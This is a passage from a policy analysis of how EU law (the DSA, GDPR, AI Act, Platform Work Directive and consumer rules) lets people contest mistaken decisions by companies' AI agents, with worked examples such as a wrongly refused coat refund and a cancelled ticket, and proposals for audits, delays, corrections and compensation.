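The most useful thing an operator can record about a successful appeal is what caused the mistake. Suppose a faulty label printer at one warehouse has linked 1,000 returned coats to the wrong parcels. At a 2% appeal rate, about 20 customers complain. If 20 reviewers each pay one refund and do nothing more, 980 customers remain out of pocket. But if the retailer compares the 20 cases, it will see that they all come from the same warehouse in the same week. It can then check every refused refund based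 on that printer's labels and repay customers who never complained.

When an appeal reveals a cause that probably affected other people, the law should require the operator to look for them, correct their cases and tell them. This would cost the retailer far more than 20 refunds, so it might be tempted to record each mistake as a one-off. A settlement body or regulator should therefore be able to ask for the causes recorded in similar appeals.

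### Random audits and collective complaints

Successful appeals can reveal a fault, but measuring how common mistakes are requires a random sample of all decisions. For the retailer, a sample of 1,000 adverse actions would give a useful estimate. If 5% of all actions are wrong, the audit would find about 50 mistakes and estimate the error rate with a margin of error of roughly 1.4 percentage points. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would cost about €13,000, a small fraction of the cost of handling appeals.

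Random audits are much worse than appeals at finding rare faults. If a fault harms 100 people out of a million, a sample of 1,000 actions has about a 10% chance of including any of them. If each of the 100 has a 2% chance of appealing, the chance that at least one appeals is about 87%. The operator needs both, because audits measure common mistakes that people put up with, while appeals can reveal rare ones.

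Auditors must also look beyond the operator's own files. An auditor who read only the warehouse entry would approve the refusal of the coat refund, because the entry shows a light parcel. For part of the sample, the auditor should ask the courier for its record and the customer for her account. An outside auditor should choose the sample so that the retailer cannot leave out its worst week.

Some people will never complain on their own, because the sum is too small or they don't realise the agent made a mistake. Fiala and Husovec suggest letting users refer cases cheaply to charities and other organisations. Article 86 of the DSA already allows certain organisations to exercise users' rights on their behalf. The ODS Network notes that the article has no quality control for the complaints these organisations submit, and proposes that platforms reimburse them for what they spend on checking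 complaints.

In the case of the faulty printer, a consumer organisation could file one complaint for all 1,000 customers. If each of them went to ADR Center separately, the standard fees would come to €500,000. ADR Center counts a case with multiple users or decisions as complex, and caps the fee for complex cases at €1,500. That cap may be unrealistically low for a dispute of this size, but even a fee ten times as high would save €485,000.

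The settlement body could rule once on whether the warehouse's labels were reliable. It should not order all 1,000 refunds, because a few of those customers may really have returned an empty box. The retailer would have to decide each refund again without the labels, and any customer it still refused could appeal individually.

The organisation would first have to discover that the 1,000 refusals had something in common, which is hard to do from outside the retailer. Operators should therefore publish their audit results and the main causes of successful appeals, broken down by type of action. If the retailer reported that mislabelled parcels had caused a third of its wrongful refusals in November, a consumer organisation could ask people who had returned something that month to send in their receipts.

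## Remedies when an agent has already acted

The DSA's remedies suit mistakes that can be corrected later much better than those that can't, because a platform can usually restore what it has taken away. A retailer, for example, can repay customers months after they lost their refunds because of a faulty label printer. But if a travel agency's AI agent wrongly cancels a ticket, the agency can't put the passenger on the flight after it has left.

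### What a successful complaint yields

If the clothing shop wins its internal appeal, the marketplace must restore the coat listing. If it wins before a settlement body instead, the body only recommends that the marketplace restore the listing. In other disputes, the body may recommend that a platform reopen an account or remove a post a user reported.

A recommendation can also cover the after-effects of a mistake. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* describes a Romanian user whose account TikTok had suspended for hate speech. The reviewers disagreed with TikTok about the post that led to the suspension, and recommended restoring it and removing the "strike" against the account. TikTok told them it had done both.

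None of this compensates the shop for the coat sales it lost while its listing was down, because a losing platform must reimburse only the expenses of the dispute.

### Compensation under Article 54

The shop would have to go to court to seek compensation for lost sales. Article 54 of the DSA gives users the right to seek compensation from an intermediary for damage or loss, in accordance with EU and national law. This right applies only if the company has breached its obligations under the Act, according to the Irish parliament's website (Oireachtas, 2023). A wrong decision is not necessarily a breach, since a marketplace can follow the procedure carefully and still be mistaken.

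Suppose the shop normally earns €200 a week from the coat. It proves by the end of the second week that the light parcel was not its own, but the marketplace restores the listing only after ten weeks. From the end of the second week, the marketplace was breaching its duty to reverse an unfounded decision without undue delay, so the shop has a good claim to €1,600 for the last eight weeks. To recover the first €400, the shop would have to show that the original removal also breached the Act, for example because the marketplace had not acted diligently.

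The shop must also prove that the breach caused the loss, as the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore points out. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *Compensation claims under the Digital Services Act*, this means showing that the loss would not have occurred if the company had complied. The shop must also quantify the loss, and the marketplace could argue that fewer people buy winter coats after Christmas. When the firm wrote its analysis, there was no case law on Article 54, and it was unclear whether the article covered emotional distress or harm to a person's reputation.

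A 2022 EU negotiating text shows that the European Parliament's version covered only "direct" damage or loss. The final article leaves out "direct", which makes it a little easier for claimants to argue for indirect losses, such as customers who went to a competitor and stayed there.

Article 54 would not help the coat customer, because her retailer is not acting as an intermediary when it refuses a refund. She could sue for the €240 under ordinary contract and consumer law, but few people would go to court over that amount.

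### How often platforms comply

Eder and colleagues report that when people complained to User Rights in 2025, the platform ended up treating the content as User Rights recommended in 64.9% of cases. The rate was close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta's platforms.

Besides rulings against platforms, this measure includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so nothing had to change, and cases in which the platform corrected itself before a ruling. It therefore does not show how often platforms obey rulings against them. At the start of a case, User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform, which can then reverse its decision. These early corrections made up 35.8% of completed cases. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another.

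User Rights found the platform's original decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. If that figure includes the early corrections, and all the percentages cover the same cases, User Rights ruled against platforms in 48.6% of all cases. Platforms carried out the ruling in 13.5% of all cases, or roughly 28% of the rulings against them. If the 84.4% covers only cases that ended in a ruling, platforms carried out roughly 35% of the rulings against them. Either way, platforms that did not correct themselves early probably did not carry out most of the rulings against them. Many of those rulings were default decisions, which platforms may feel less obliged to follow.

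The second measure is how often complainants got what they wanted, either through an early correction or through a ruling that the platform carried out. This happened in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta's platforms.

Other evidence on compliance is thin. Appeals Centre Europe still doesn't receive consistent data on whether platforms carry out its rulings. Eunseo Hong of Courthouse News reported that Meta had implemented about 100 of the Centre's reversals by August 2025, but that count means little without the number Meta ignored. The DSA requires platforms to publish the share of rulings they implement, which should eventually allow better comparisons. The European Commission's outside study lists implementation among the system's five problem areas. The Commission discussed Article 21 with very large platforms and national regulators at a workshop in October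 2026.

Early correction would suit agents' decisions, because the coat customer would get her money without waiting for a ruling that the retailer might ignore.

### Which actions an operator can undo

Appeals Centre Europe takes between two weeks and three months to issue a ruling, and 65 days on average. The table below compares that average with how long different harms take to become permanent. Apart from the 65 days, the periods are illustrative.

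| Agent's action | Can the operator undo it? | When the harm becomes permanent | What a ruling after 65 days can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a refund | Yes | Usually never, unless the customer misses a bill in the meantime | Full repayment |
| Closes an account | Yes, while the data still exist | When the operator deletes the data, perhaps after 30 days | A reopened but possibly empty account |
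| Removes a winter coat listing | Yes, but not the missed sales | Week by week during the season | A listing that returns as winter ends |
| Reports the wrong person to a fraud register | The entry, but not what others did because of it | When a bank or landlord relies on it, perhaps within days | A corrected entry, though the flat may be gone |
| Rejects a job applicant | Only until the employer fills the job | After a few weeks | A finding that the rejection was wrong |
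| Cancels a ticket that the airline resells | No | When the airline sells the last seat, perhaps within minutes | Money |
| Sends a false message | No | When somebody reads it | A correction |

Only the refund can still be mostly put right after the 65-day wait. The operator could have undone several of the other actions on the first day, but after 65 days it is too late. For example, a closed account is easy to reopen until a routine clean-up deletes the customer's photos.

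Before deploying an agent, operators should therefore work out which of its actions they can reverse, and for how long. When Shi and DiFranzo looked for recovery procedures, they found little public documentation. Whether an action can be reversed also depends on other companies. A travel agency may be able to withdraw a cancellation from its own system within an hour, but the airline may already have sold the seat.

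### Holding an action until people can object

The best protection against an irreversible mistake is to delay the action. The agent would tell the affected person what it was about to do, why, and how long they had to object. If they objected, an employee would decide; otherwise, the agent could go ahead when the period ended.

The length of the delay should depend on the action. Thirty days would be reasonable before an operator deletes a customer's files, with a reminder in case the first message went to spam. An operator cancelling a ticket might be able to wait only a few hours, because the fee may rise as departure approaches.

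A delay is worthwhile when it prevents a larger average loss than it costs. Suppose 1% of a travel agency's cancellations are mistakes, each mistake costs a passenger €600, and 80% of the affected passengers would object in time. The delay then prevents an average loss of €4.80 per cancellation (0.01 × 0.8 × €600), so the agency should wait if waiting costs less than that. If it costs more, the agency could still delay the riskiest cancellations, such as those for a passenger who did not make the request.

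Sometimes an agent's restriction is easier to reverse than the action it prevents. If a bank's agent suspects that a thief is emptying an account, it should block the transfer immediately and let the customer object afterwards, because the bank can release the money later but may never recover it from the thief.

A delay would also defeat the purpose of some actions. An agent that helps an employee report a violent manager shouldn't give that manager a day to object. In such cases, a person could approve the message before the agent sends it.

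### Interim suspension

After someone complains, an interim measure can stop the harm from growing while a reviewer considers the case. The DSA offers little help with this, because a restriction normally stays in place during an appeal. Under Article 51, national regulators can adopt interim measures or ask a court to do so, "to avoid the risk of serious harm". But they use these powers to enforce the Act against companies, and a settlement body cannot order anything.

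Courts can act faster. Daniel Holznagel writes in Verfassungsblog's *The Digital Services Act wants you to “sue” Facebook over content decisions* (2021) that German courts often grant speedy preliminary measures in disputes with platforms, and that Germany's Constitutional Court once used one to order Facebook to restore an account. He puts the financial risk of such proceedings at €3,000 to €5,000, which would be too much to risk over a €240 refund.

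For agents' decisions, a settlement body should be able to order a temporary measure within a day or two. It would consider how strong the complaint looks and which side's harm would be harder to repair. The man on the fraud register has a strong case for a temporary warning on his entry, because the warning would do the landlord almost no harm and he could lose a loan without it.

### Correcting false information

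An operator can tell recipients that a message was wrong, though it can't make them forget it. The action trace should show everyone the agent sent the message to. The operator would write to each of them, identify the original message, and state which part was false. It would also ask them to reverse anything they had done because of the message and to pass the correction on to anyone they had told.

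Data protection law already has a similar rule. A company that corrects or deletes personal data must generally inform everyone it shared the data with, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. When an agent has made a false accusation, the law should also set a short deadline and require the operator to send the accused person a copy of the correction. The man on the fraud register could then show it to the bank that turned him down.

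A correction can also spread the accusation further. If the landlord sent a correction to the man's employer, who had never heard of the report, the employer might wonder whether the accusation was true. The operator should therefore send corrections only to those who received the false information.

### Repayment and fixed compensation

Repayment should put the person in the financial position they would have been in without the mistake. The coat customer would get her €240 and be reimbursed for any costs the delay caused, such as an overdraft fee. The operator should owe this even if it used the agent carefully, because it has no right to keep money she should have received.

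Some losses are real but hard to prove, such as a missed family visit or three weeks of worrying about a fraud accusation. Fixed compensation avoids the problems of proof that make Article 54 difficult to use. The EU's 2004 regulation on air passengers' rights, for example, set compensation at €250, €400 or €600, based mainly on flight distance. Passengers who qualify don't have to prove their losses.

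A similar scale for agents could set payments by the type of action and how long the operator took to correct it. People whose losses exceed the payment should still be able to claim the rest in court. Some people would be tempted to invent harm to get a payment, so the operator should have to pay only when a reviewer has confirmed the mistake or the operator has missed a deadline.

Compensating successful complainants would do little to make operators more careful. Suppose a retailer wrongly refuses 100 refunds of €240 and only two customers complain. It repays €480 and keeps €23,520. To remove that gain, the retailer would have to pay each complainant another €11,760, which is far out of proportion to their loss. Finding and repaying the other 98 customers would be fairer.

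### The refund and the ticket

The table applies these remedies to the refused coat refund and to the ticket of the colleague who still wanted to fly.

| Remedy | Coat refund | Colleague's ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | No need to delay the refusal, but the retailer keeps the account data until the customer can no longer appeal | The agent cancels the first traveller's ticket and asks the colleague before cancelling the other |
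| Interim suspension | The retailer reopens the account and marks the fraud record as disputed | The agency books another seat while it investigates |
| Correction | The retailer deletes the record, which it has not shared | The agency tells the airline and the colleague's employer that the colleague did not cancel |
| Repayment | €240 and any costs of the delay | The fare, or the extra cost of a replacement ticket |
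| Fixed compensation | A small sum if the retailer misses its deadline | A larger sum if the colleague cannot travel |

A slow review of the refund is tolerable as long as the retailer eventually pays. The outcome for the ticket depends almost entirely on the first two rows, because once the plane has left, even a reviewer who fully sides with the colleague can award only money and an apology.

The approach in the first row also requires the least work, because if the agency's rules prevented an agent from cancelling a passenger's ticket without that passenger's consent, the colleague would have nothing to complain about.

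### Whether rulings should be binding

A remedy does little good if the operator can ignore it. Verfassungsblog's *Moderation Made in Europe* counts "the right not to enforce the rulings" as part of platforms' considerable power. The Commission's 2020 draft would have required platforms to enforce the rulings.

Holznagel objected that the draft would create private "de facto courts", because a user could force a platform to appear before a body it had not chosen and to obey the ruling. The draft mentioned only the user's right to go to court afterwards, so he concluded that the platform would have no such right. In his view, the EU had no power to create these bodies, and denying platforms access to a real court would violate their fundamental rights.

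He also doubted that private bodies could be cheap, independent and good all at once. Under an earlier German law, having such a body review a social media decision cost about as much as a small court case. He would have kept out-of-court settlement voluntary and improved the courts instead, by making quick injunctions a standard measure, capping the costs, and requiring foreign platforms to have a representative in the EU who could accept court papers.

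The access-to-justice objection is the strongest, but it does not rule out every kind of binding decision. The law could give an operator, say, 30 days to challenge a ruling in court, and make the ruling binding if the operator does not challenge it.

The prediction about costs has proved only partly correct. Appeals Centre Europe charges €95 per case, far less than the court costs Holznagel describes. But it issues many rulings without seeing the content, and platforms have little reason to fight a ruling they can ignore. If rulings became binding, platforms would probably send more lawyers, and cases would take longer.

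Binding rulings would also make a settlement body's mistakes more serious. A retailer wrongly ordered to refund €240 loses that amount, but if the body wrongly orders a fraud register to delete a true report, the next landlord may lose much more.

### A financial ombudsman

Supporters of binding rulings can point to financial ombudsmen, who have long decided disputes between customers and companies outside the courts. In Ireland, a customer first complains to the bank or insurer. If that fails, the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman handles the case free of charge. It usually starts with mediation, and if the two sides can't agree, it investigates and issues a decision.

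The ombudsman can order a financial company to put right what it did and pay up to €500,000 in compensation. The decision binds both sides unless one of them appeals to the High Court within 35 days. Customers generally have six years to complain.

This answers part of Holznagel's criticism, because the company can still go to court. But the ombudsman is a public office created by statute, whereas most settlement bodies are private organisations that compete for cases and depend on fees, so binding powers may not work as well for them. Financial companies also need a licence to operate, which gives them a stronger reason to cooperate than a small online shop has.

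A cautious version for agents would make rulings binding only up to a few thousand euros, and only after the operator had a fair chance to present its evidence. The dispute body could also issue binding orders to reopen an account or correct a false statement. Larger claims would still go to court.

### Card chargebacks

A chargeback gets money back without a court or an ombudsman. The customer tells the bank that issued her card that a retailer owes her a refund. If the bank accepts the claim, it uses the card network's rules to take the payment back from the retailer's bank, which normally recovers it from the retailer. The retailer can contest this with evidence, such as proof that she never returned the goods. If the banks still disagree, the card network decides.

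For most disputes about goods, Visa and Mastercard allow 120 days, often counted from the payment or the expected delivery date. The customer can't recover more than they paid. These rules come from the networks' contracts with banks rather than from a law on consumer disputes, and a customer who paid by bank transfer can't use them.

Chargebacks work well because the card network controls the flow of money. Unlike a platform dealing with a settlement body, the retailer can't ignore the result, because its bank can deduct the €240 from later sales. The customer may also get the money back before there is a final decision, which leaves the retailer waiting instead.

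A chargeback can only return money the customer has paid. The coat customer could recover her €240 by showing her bank the posting receipt, but the retailer would not have to reopen her account or delete the fraud record. Its agent might even treat the chargeback as further evidence of fraud. The passenger could perhaps recover the fare, if it was paid by card, but not the cost of missing the trip. The man on the fraud register paid the landlord nothing, so there is no payment to reverse.

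## Other EU rights to reasons and review, and the routes to an extension

The man on the fraud register can't use a chargeback or the DSA, but data protection law gives him some help. Several other EU laws also entitle people to reasons or a review when a company uses software to make decisions about them. These laws cover different decisions, and two EU reform packages are changing some of the laws.

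### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, 2016) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 generally bars a company from basing a decision about someone solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is allowed if the company needs it to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human look at it.

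Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the company normally has a month to answer. Unlike a platform under the DSA, the company does not have to send reasons with each decision.

Two judgments of the Court of Justice have made these rights more useful. The first, from December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a lender to refuse a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

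This reasoning suits agents, which often act on another company's output. If an outside firm supplied the coat retailer's fraud score, and the agent had refused the refund mainly because of that score, the customer could demand an explanation from the firm too. In her case the parcel's weight mattered more, so probably only the retailer would have to explain the refusal.

The second judgment, from February 2025, concerned a phone company's refusal to give someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the company claims some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection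 authority or court, which decides what the person may see.

The Court also suggested that a company might satisfy the duty by explaining how different data would have changed the result. That would be a poor explanation for the coat customer, who would learn from "We would have paid if the parcel had weighed 1.5 kg" that the weight mattered, but not that the parcel belonged to somebody else.

Article 22 has two weak points. A company may claim that an employee made the decision, although courts can examine whether that is true. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in closing some Uber drivers' accounts over suspected fraud had been little more than symbolic. It is also unclear how significant an effect must be for Article 22 to apply. The Dun & Bradstreet case concerned a €10 phone contract, which suggests that small sums do not rule out a claim, but a retailer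 could still argue that losing €240 once is not comparable to being denied credit. The account closure and the fraud record give the customer a better argument.

### What data protection law adds for the customer and the man on the register

Other GDPR rights apply even if no automated decision meets the Article 22 test. The customer can ask for a copy of her personal data. The retailer linked the warehouse entry to her order and used it against her, so she has a strong claim to see it, including the tracking number. She can also demand that the retailer correct the fraud record. A data protection authority could order the retailer to comply with these requests, but not to pay the €240.

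The man on the register has further rights. An organisation that obtains personal data from someone else must generally, within a month, inform the person the data is about. There are exceptions, such as when this would seriously undermine the purpose of the processing. He can also ask the register for any information it has about the entry's source, which should lead him to the landlord. If he disputes the entry's accuracy, Article 18 lets him demand that the register stop using it while it checks, with limited exceptions.

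That comes close to the interim suspension he needs. But it is hard to enforce, because he must find the right organisations, prove his identity and perhaps wait for a busy authority to act. If the register ignores the landlord's mistake, no settlement body has to rule on it within 90 days.

### How the GDPR and the DSA overlap

A person can have rights under both laws at once. On 17 September 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*. The guidelines accept that even a recommender system's choice of what to show someone may be an Article 22 decision, particularly when it can have serious consequences.

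If choosing posts can qualify, the case for automatic account closures is much stronger. The storage customer whose account an agent closed over a suspicious payment card has no rights under the DSA procedure, because the company did not act on the stored files. Under the GDPR, the reason for the closure matters less than its effect, so the customer might be able to demand human review.

The overlap also means two authorities could examine the same account closure. The EDPB wants data protection authorities and the DSA's regulators to consult each other in such cases, partly to avoid making inconsistent decisions or punishing a company twice. This would help authorities more than complainants, who would still need to decide where to complain first.

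### What the wider digital omnibus would change

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. The package consisted of a proposal on the AI Act, which is now law, and a wider one that includes the GDPR. The wider proposal would have let companies rely on the contract exception in Article 22 even if a person could have made the same decision. That would have made it easier for a retailer to justify leaving refunds entirely to an agent.

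A Council draft dropped this change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a European association of digital rights groups. The member states then agreed their negotiating position in October. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own, so the final wording of the GDPR amendments is still open.

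The Commission also proposed letting companies refuse or charge for access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. A retailer might use such a rule against a customer who wants a tracking number to win a refund dispute. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, notes that Uber drivers have also used access requests to defend their rights. Turki reports on a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the omnibus would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

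### Explanations under the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person demand a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when an operator bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be solely automated.

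The systems are those listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes AI for screening job applicants and for deciding whether to end a work contract. It normally doesn't include a shop's refund agent. Nannini and colleagues classify customer-service agents as high-risk only when companies integrate them into credit or insurance decisions.

Article 86 provides only a right to an explanation and sets no deadline for giving one. The operator does not have to reconsider or reverse the decision. Under Article 85 anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, but the authority uses complaints to supervise the market rather than to settle individual disputes. Article 86 is also not among the duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover under the Act, so penalties depend on national rules.

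The AI omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The omnibus kept the right to an explanation in Article 86 but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), those rules apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026, but until December 2027 a company can argue that the right covers no systems.

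High-risk systems already in use by December 2027 come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, unless they are intended for public authorities. A recruiter could therefore keep an older screening agent outside Article 86 for years, though frequent updates might eventually count as a significant change. The Article 26 duty to tell people that a high-risk system is being used to make decisions about them also starts in December 2027.

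### Business users and consumers

The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 (P2B) gives the clothing shop a second set of rights. When a marketplace restricts, suspends or terminates a business user's service, it must state the specific facts and the contract term it relied on. It must usually give 30 days' notice before ending the service completely. Unless the marketplace is small, it must also run a free complaints system and name at least two mediators it is willing to work with. Mediation is voluntary, and the mediator cannot impose a result.

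These duties do not depend on the information the shop provided. A marketplace that suspends the shop for slow deliveries must therefore give it reasons under P2B, even if a court decides that the DSA does not cover conduct.

The planned repeal of P2B could therefore eventually deprive sellers of a right that the DSA may not replace. The European Parliament paper *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* says the repeal is planned because the DSA made P2B partly redundant. A revised Council text of the European Commission's proposal, dated 17 June 2026, still included the repeal in its title. If lawmakers go ahead, they should first make clear that the DSA procedure covers suspensions over conduct.

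The consumer dispute bodies that could hear the coat dispute operate under a 2013 directive. The directive does not generally require retailers to take part, and whether a ruling binds them depends on the national scheme. A revision agreed in 2025 will require retailers to answer a dispute body's invitation within a set time, but they may decline.

### Platform work

The most detailed protection comes from the Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, whether they are employees or self-employed. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

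Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that causes equivalent harm. The staff who oversee the automated systems need the training and authority to override them, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

Article 11 entitles workers to an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, and to a contact person to discuss it with. For the most serious decisions, including suspensions and refusals to pay for work, the platform must provide written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which may include changing or abandoning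 the system.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Reasons owed | Human review | Outside body | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 17, 20 and 21 | A listed restriction based on the user's information | Facts, rule, automation and redress, when the restriction starts | Qualified staff supervise appeals | Settlement body | None |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, on request | On request, if the company relies on a contract or consent | Data protection authority | Binding orders on data rights |
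| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the decision's main elements, on request | None | Market surveillance authority | No individual ruling |
| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | A decision about a platform worker that an automated system takes or supports | Explanation, with written reasons for serious decisions | A person decides on suspensions, and the platform answers review requests within two weeks | No new dispute body | Binding court judgment |
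| P2B | A restriction on a business user | Facts and contract term | Complaints system, with no express human requirement | Mediator | None, unless the parties settle |
| Consumer dispute directive | A contract dispute between a consumer and a trader | None from the trader beforehand | By the dispute body | Consumer dispute body | Varies by country and scheme |

People can also go to court under all of these rules, subject to national procedure.

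### The refund and the suspended courier

Nothing in the table requires the retailer to give the coat customer written reasons automatically. She can request her data and probably find the tracking number within a month. If Article 22 applies, she can also insist that an employee reconsider the account closure and the refusal. If the employee still says no, the consumer dispute body can help only if the retailer agrees to take part or national law requires it to.

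Suppose a food delivery company's AI agent detects a courier's account signing in from two phones on the same evening. It concludes that the courier has lent the account to someone else and suspends it on a Friday night. In fact, he had replaced a broken phone between deliveries.

Under the Platform Work Directive, the agent should never have suspended the account on its own. A member of staff might have asked about the phone first. If the company had still suspended the account, the courier would have received written reasons that day and a reply to his complaint within two weeks. But if he earns €400 a week, a two-week wait for a correction could cost him €800.

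His position is weaker if his country has missed the transposition deadline, because a worker generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. He would have to rely on the GDPR instead, which applies without national legislation. Article 86 of the AI Act should add a right to an explanation from December 2027, but it does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right.

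The customer and the courier both lack an independent body that is free to use, examines the agent's evidence and can require the company to take part. The courier has good rights against the company itself, but if those are not enough, must go to court or an authority. The customer may have a suitable dispute body, but the retailer can often refuse to take part.

### Is platform work the better model?

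For decisions by agents, the Platform Work Directive is a better starting point than the DSA in most respects. Its protections depend on what happened to the worker, whereas the DSA's depend on whether the platform acted on information the user supplied. The directive therefore covers a suspension based on two phones as clearly as one based on an offensive message. It also covers decisions that software only supports, so a company can't avoid the rules by having somebody click "approve".

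The directive also deals better with evidence and repair. A court can order the platform to disclose relevant evidence it controls, including confidential information, with suitable protection. The platform must also change a faulty system, much as the retailer should after discovering that one label printer caused 1,000 wrongful refusals.

But requiring a person to make every suspension decision would not suit all agents. A courier company whose agent detects a stolen account needs to lock it immediately, and applying the requirement literally could leave the thief in control until somebody reads the alert. For other businesses, the rule should allow a short automatic block, followed by a human decision within hours.

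Cost is the other limit. Suppose that 50,000 of the million adverse actions the large retailer's agent takes each year are account closures. At five minutes each, employees would need about 4,170 hours to decide them, which would cost about €167,000 at €40 an hour. Deciding all million actions this way would take 52 full-time employees, cost €3.3 million, and encourage employees to approve refusals without reading them. A person should therefore decide on account closures and accusations in advance, but review refund decisions only when customers object.

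There is also less reason to give shoppers all of these protections, since a suspended courier may lose his income, while most customers can shop elsewhere. The parts worth copying are the trigger, the deadlines and the duty to repair. The DSA remains the better model for outside review, and its notice procedure is more useful for people who have no relationship with the operator.

### A broader reading of the DSA

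Courts could extend the DSA without new legislation by accepting that ChatGPT is a hybrid service with hosting and platform functions, and that "information" includes how users behave. Lorente and Gardhouse's analysis supports the first step, and Husovec's reading supports the second.

This is probably the quickest way to help people whose accounts AI companies close over private prompts, since they could at least gain a right to reasons. Sellers and users suspended over conduct would also benefit. A suitable case might still take years to reach the Court of Justice.

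No plausible reading would help the coat customer. Extending "hosting" to every business with customer records, such as her retailer, would remove the limits that lawmakers wrote into the Act and impose duties on companies that had no reason to expect them.

### Amending the DSA after the evaluation

The Commission opened a call for evidence on the DSA on 4 December 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026), the Commission will accept responses until 22 January 2027 and aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027. The topics include which services the Act covers, internal complaints, settlement bodies and the Act's relationship with other EU laws.

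None of the announced topics is specifically about agents, but evidence about agents could still be submitted under them. Settlement bodies could submit the cases they turn away because a platform says it acted on behaviour. AI companies could be asked why they close accounts, and consumer groups could show how often people bring refund disputes to the wrong place.

An evaluation does not change the law. The DSA took three years and two months to get from the Commission's proposal to full application. If the Commission proposed amendments in early 2028 and they took as long, users would first benefit in spring 2031.

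The best use of this route would be to cover conduct expressly and give users of AI assistants an internal appeal and outside review when a company closes their account. That would fit an act about online services. Adding retailers, employers and landlords would turn the act into a general law on automated decisions, supervised by regulators who may know little about consumer contracts or employment.

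### A new right in AI or consumer law

Lawmakers could instead extend Article 86 of the AI Act. The Commission must assess every year whether the Annex III list needs amending, and by August 2028 it must report on whether to add whole new areas. But classifying refund agents as high-risk would impose duties on risk management, documentation and human oversight as well as the duty to explain decisions, so a small shop would have to pay for much more than its customers need.

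Separating the right from the high-risk list would be the most coherent approach, because it could protect customers, applicants and strangers. Any operator whose agent withholds money, closes an account or accuses someone would then owe reasons and a review, however the Act classifies the system. But the political climate is unfavourable. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, and the 2026 omnibus delayed existing duties and added no general right of review.

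Consumer law offers an earlier opportunity. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would turn the existing directive on unfair commercial practices into a directly applicable regulation. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) counts nearly twenty new obligations in the proposal's chapter on digital fairness. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, so they can still amend the proposal.

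According to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026), the proposal would give consumers the right to communicate with a human in customer service, as well as rights when they use an AI agent to buy something. The provision on agents therefore concerns the customer's own software, but the coat customer's problem is with the retailer's software.

Speaking to a human would help the customer only if that person could see the warehouse entry and pay the refund. A retailer can satisfy a right to human contact by having an employee read the AI agent's message aloud, without reviewing the decision. Lawmakers could strengthen the right by requiring written reasons, a deadline and access to an employee with authority to reverse the decision. They could also require retailers to take part when a customer brings a complaint to a consumer dispute body.

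EU consumer law already includes similar rights for loan applicants. Under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, people whose creditworthiness a lender assesses automatically can demand an explanation, give their view and ask for a human review. Applying a lighter version of these rights to refused refunds would extend an existing idea.

*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough when AI agents are involved. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at EDRi, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal as a whole leaves too much responsibility with users. A right to complain has the same weakness, since the customer must notice the mistake and pursue it. This is a reason to add audits and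 automatic repayment while keeping the right to complain.

This route would also leave out the man on the register, who isn't the landlord's customer, and rejected job applicants, who aren't buying anything. They would still depend on data protection law and, for recruitment, the AI Act.

### Voluntary schemes by AI companies

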